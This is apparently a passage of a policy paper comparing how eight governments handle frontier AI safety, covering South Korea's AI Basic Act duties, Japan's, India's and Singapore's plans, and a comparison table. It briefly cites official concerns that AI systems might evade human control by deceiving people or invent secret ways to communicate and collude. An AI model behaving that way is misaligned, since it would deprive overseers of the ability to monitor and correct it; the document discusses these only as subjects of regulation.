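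How far a country is behind the leader in AI is likely to affect how its government ranks growth and safety. Ministers who think their country's companies are behind have a reason to resist rules that would slow those companies down, as French ministers did in Brussels in 2023. They have much less reason to resist a rule that would only bind foreign companies.

If EU membership explains the differences, member states will have legal duties for frontier models whatever their ministers prefer. If the explanation is state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, the differences should show up in staff and budgets. A capable state would open a well-equipped testing body early, while a weaker one might publish a good document and do little to implement it.

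Military rivalry probably influences which dangers officials study. A government that fears an armed enemy will look first at cyberattacks and weapons, give security agencies a large role, and hesitate to slow its own developers unless the enemy slows its own too.

Other explanations are possible. Sun and Chen use income and research capacity to explain who governs AI. Their explanation overlaps with several of those above, but it doesn't address how governments treat catastrophic risk.

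### South Korea's frontier duties

South Korea founded an Economic Planning Board in 1961 and ran five-year plans from 1962 until the 1990s. In 1994 the government merged the board into the finance ministry. Its AI Basic Act partly revives the old form of planning by requiring the science ministry to draw up a national AI plan every three years. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The country's AI Safety Institute had already opened in November 2024.

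Most of the Act is about promoting industry. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, reports that lawmakers put the share at 80 to 90 per cent. But Article 32 also places safety duties on the developers of very large models. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, lists three conditions that a model must meet before these duties apply:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
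- It represents the state of the art.
- It could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights.

The figure is the total number of operations over all of training, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) makes clear, although Eichen and others give it as operations per second. It matches the reporting threshold in President Biden's repealed order and is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

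A developer whose model qualifies must manage the model's risks throughout its life. Under the science ministry's guidance, people independent of the company's development, business and marketing teams assess the risks, and the company updates its record of them every quarter. After taking a measure to reduce a risk, the company must reassess the risk to see whether the measure worked. It also needs a trained incident team, which must tell the ministry about a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it, report on its initial response within seven days, and explain within 15 days how it resolved the problem.

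The guidelines list loss of control, along with major malfunctions, as an example of such an incident. They are not legally binding, but they explain to developers how the ministry interprets a binding law. None of the other three countries added here has gone this far.

The penalties are weak. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the ministry would fine a company only if it ignored an order to correct a violation, and that the maximum fine was 30 million won, or about $20,000. If chips rent for $2 an hour each, that would cover 20 minutes of a training run on 30,000 chips. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

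In January 2026, South Korean officials believed that no model in the world met all three conditions, so the duties affected no one at first. They called the duties a world first, though similar EU duties had applied since August 2025. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the high threshold ensures that very few models will ever qualify. That may prove wrong if training runs keep growing, but a country trying to catch up could still accept such a law because the compliance costs would fall on leading foreign companies before its own.

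### Japan, India and Singapore

Japan published national economic plans from the 1950s until 1999, and in 2001 it merged its Economic Planning Agency into a new Cabinet Office, which now leads work on AI. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 promotes research and sets no fines, according to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*. The law requires the government to have an AI plan, and the Cabinet approved the first in December 2025. *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026) followed seven months later.

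A goal of the second plan was for Japan to become "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The plan also warned of autonomous cyberattacks and "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions", but did not name loss of control. Japan had come closer to the subject in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. Under the code of conduct the G7 agreed that year, developers should consider whether a model might copy itself or train other models.

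Japan's AI Safety Institute dates from February 2024. In December 2025 the government planned to double the institute's staff (Asia News Network, *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*, 2025). The July plan goes further, with measures to recruit technical experts, evaluate frontier models for threats to national security, and pass the results to the ministries that write the rules. The plan names the ministries responsible for each measure and usually designates one as the lead. China's five-year plan does not do this for AI safety, so Japan's plan is more practical on this point, even though Japan stopped making economic plans a generation ago.

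India had a Planning Commission from 1950 and twelve five-year plans, the last ending in 2017. In January 2015 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government replaced the commission with NITI Aayog, an advisory body that, unlike the commission, has no role in distributing money to the states. NITI Aayog wrote India's first AI strategy in 2018, which gave it a larger role in AI strategy than France's planners ever had. By 2025 the electronics ministry had taken the lead, and its committee wrote the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Government of India, 2025). The guidelines give NITI Aayog only an advisory role. India announced its own AI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a network of research centres.

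The Indian committee listed loss of control among its six main categories of AI risk. It also worried that AI systems might invent secret ways of communicating and work together. It recommended human review at critical decision points and, where machines act too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These proposals are more specific than anything in China's five-year plan, but they are voluntary. One of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and it saw no present need for a separate AI law.

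The committee wanted India to classify risks using "empirical evidence of harm", and proposed a national database of AI incidents to supply it. The database would help with deepfakes and biased hiring, but it would contain no evidence about kinds of catastrophe that had not yet happened. The committee partly made up for this by recommending scenario planning and simulation exercises, which Massé would have recognised, but it listed them among the long-term tasks.

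Singapore had a development plan in the early 1960s but has since relied on other means. Its Economic Development Board attracts chosen industries, the state owns large companies, and ministers appoint committees every few years to rethink economic strategy. Research funding still comes in five-year programmes. Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy replaced a 2019 strategy that concentrated on particular sectors. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), published in Ethos, a journal of Singapore's Civil Service College, describes the change as a move towards using AI throughout the economy. Singapore has no general AI law. In January 2026 it issued a voluntary framework for AI agents, which advises companies to limit what an agent can do and to keep people accountable for it.

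Singapore made a university research centre its AI Safety Institute in 2024. The following year the government hosted a meeting of scientists from many countries, including China and the United States, who agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI, but the scientists wrote it, and it does not bind Singapore's ministries.

### Eight countries side by side

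The conditions in the table are rough judgements. "Frontier" combines whether a country has leading developers with how far it is behind the leader, because the two are nearly the same thing. "Legal duty" means a duty on developers to manage the most serious risks of frontier models.

| Country | Planning | Regime | Frontier | EU | State capacity | Military rivalry | Safety body announced | Official text names loss of control | Legal duty |
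|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Working | One-party | Close behind | No | High | High | 2025 | Yes | No |
| France | Past | Competitive | Behind | Yes | High | Medium | 2025 | Through the EU code | Yes, from the EU |
| United States | None | Competitive | Leads | No | High | High | 2023 | In a repealed order | In some states |
| Britain | None | Competitive | Hosts a leading laboratory | No | High | Medium | 2023 | Yes | No |
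| South Korea | Past | Competitive | Behind | No | High | High | 2024 | In guidelines | Yes, with no fines before 2027 |
| Japan | Past | Competitive | Behind | No | High | High | 2024 | Not in its AI plan | No |
| India | Past | Competitive | Behind | No | Medium | High | 2025 | Yes | No |
| Singapore | State steering | Dominant party | Behind | No | High | Low | 2024 | In a research list it hosted | No |

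The American entry refers to Biden's 2023 order, which covered models that might evade human control by deceiving people. All eight governments signed the 2023 Bletchley summit declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control", so the column includes only texts from each country's own institutions or, for France, from the EU.

### What the comparison rules out

South Korea and Japan have the same entry for every condition in the table, but only South Korea has a legal duty for frontier models. No combination of these conditions can therefore explain the difference, at least when measured this coarsely.

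*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) offers a political explanation. South Korea's science ministry wanted to pass a law quickly and extend its authority to AI, but it had to satisfy citizen groups and progressive lawmakers who wanted strict safeguards. It therefore started from the EU's law and made it milder. After the Korean law passed, the ministry used the detailed rules to narrow the law's reach, because the government wanted South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Park is not neutral, having criticised the Act before it took effect and favouring separate rules for each sector, but the ministry funded the research and had no reason to want this conclusion.

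Public anger over AI in South Korea had mostly concerned harms other than loss of control. Lee describes a chatbot that its makers withdrew in 2021 for abusive language, and a 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes, many of underage girls. The duties for frontier models may have become law largely because they were part of a wider package that people wanted for other reasons.

Planning alone also explains legal duties poorly. Of the four countries that have given up national plans, France and South Korea have such duties, while Japan and India do not. China still makes national plans and has no such duties.

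Regime type does not easily explain why China and India, which have very different political systems, have the same three outcomes. Both announced a safety body in 2025, both have official texts that name loss of control, and neither imposes a legal duty. Regime type also does not easily explain why Vietnam and China differ. Both are one-party states with five-year plans, but Park notes that Vietnam enacted a general AI law in December 2025, whereas China has written separate rules for applications such as deepfakes. Regime type does explain why Chinese assessors spend so much effort on political content.

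EU membership fully explains France's legal duty but cannot explain South Korea's. If Park is right, EU law can also shape the rules of countries outside the EU, which makes the explanation more useful but harder to test. A supporter could say that the EU influenced South Korea while Japan resisted its influence, but would then need to explain why the two countries responded differently.

State capacity does not explain which country leads on safety. Ethos notes that Singapore ranked first in the International Monetary Fund's index of readiness for AI, yet Singapore was not the first to open a safety body and has no legal duty. India probably has the least capacity of the eight, but it wrote one of the clearest passages on loss of control. Capacity may still determine what happens after publication, since India's guidelines include a request for "adequate resources" for the institute but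 no sum.

Military rivalry explains what countries' AI safety work covers better than it explains the work's timing or legal force. It is consistent with the American emphasis on hacking and Japan's evaluations for national security. But Japan and South Korea both have hostile, nuclear-armed neighbours, and they chose different kinds of law.

The presence of frontier developers is most useful for explaining when countries announced their safety bodies, since Britain and the United States were first. China doesn't fit this pattern as well, because its developers were closer to the frontier than those of Japan, South Korea or Singapore, but it announced its body later. One possible reason is that the body is mainly China's counterpart to foreign institutes, while the cyberspace regulator was already assessing models at home. Being close to the frontier also does not lead to legal duties. None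 of the three countries nearest the frontier has imposed such duties nationally, perhaps because they would burden its own companies.

### Explanations that cannot be separated

Britain and the United States are the only countries in the table without a planning tradition, and they also have the strongest links to leading Western laboratories. Either fact could explain their early start. Canada and Australia help to separate the two explanations because they have neither a planning tradition nor a leading laboratory. Canada announced its institute in 2024, at about the same time as Japan, Singapore and South Korea, and Australia waited until late 2025. Both dates suggest that the laboratories mattered more than the absence of planning, but two more countries are still a small sample.

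China poses a similar problem, because it is the only one of the eight with a working system of five-year plans and also the only one-party state. Vietnam has the same combination, so adding it would not help. Malaysia would be more useful, since it has five-year plans and its governments have lost elections. India before 2015 would have been better still, because it was a large democracy with a powerful planning commission, but the commission was gone before governments began writing AI strategies.

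France is the only EU member in the table, so comparing countries cannot separate an effect of membership from an effect of anything else particular to France. The two can be told apart here only because the legal texts show where the duty came from.

Even a perfect match in a table this small would prove little. Each of the six conditions is reduced to two values, which gives 64 possible combinations. The eight countries cover only seven, because Japan and South Korea have the same one.

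Chance can also produce an impressive pattern. If the eight safety bodies had appeared in random order, the two countries without a planning tradition would have taken the first two places one time in 28, or about 4 per cent. But a researcher might have noticed other patterns, since six conditions and three outcomes allow 18 comparisons. If these were independent and each had a one-in-28 chance of a perfect match, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 1 − (27/28)¹⁸, or 48 per cent. This figure is only illustrative because real comparisons overlap.

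The countries' strategies are not independent of one another either. Officials from different safety institutes meet and test models together, and governments copy one another's laws. South Korea took the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill, according to Park. The bill then lapsed when Canada's parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

### When policies changed

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems. Japan's regime, alliances and planning history were the same in 2026 as in 2023, so they alone cannot explain why its policy changed.

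The dates give little support to the idea that changes in planning bodies drive AI safety policy. Japan gave up its planning agency 23 years before it founded a safety institute. India replaced its planning commission ten years before it issued the guidelines on loss of control. France announced INESIA in January 2025, four months before a decree created its present planning body. South Korea set up a new Ministry of Planning and Budget in January 2026, the same month the AI Basic Act took effect, but the National Assembly had passed the Act more than a year earlier.

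New capabilities fit the dates better. Singapore published its framework for AI agents in January 2026, China issued its own guidelines on agents in May, and Japan rewrote its plan in July. These countries have very different planning systems, but companies in all three had begun to use agents. The Japanese drafters gave this as their reason. They normally intend to revise the plan once a year, but wrote that the situation had changed significantly in six months.

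International meetings may have set some of the other dates. Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted the four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. Britain launched its institute at its own summit, South Korea opened one six months after hosting, and France announced INESIA ten days before its summit. The Indian committee published its guidelines three months before the Delhi summit and wrote that India should "deliver tangible outcomes" as host. A government that offers to host may already care about the subject, but a fixed date and foreign visitors also give officials a deadline for acting on long-term risks.

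Neither capabilities nor summits can explain why governments sometimes moved in opposite directions. On 26 December 2024, South Korea's National Assembly voted to impose duties on frontier developers. Less than four weeks later, President Trump repealed those in the United States. Both governments were considering the same models, but the United States had just changed presidents.
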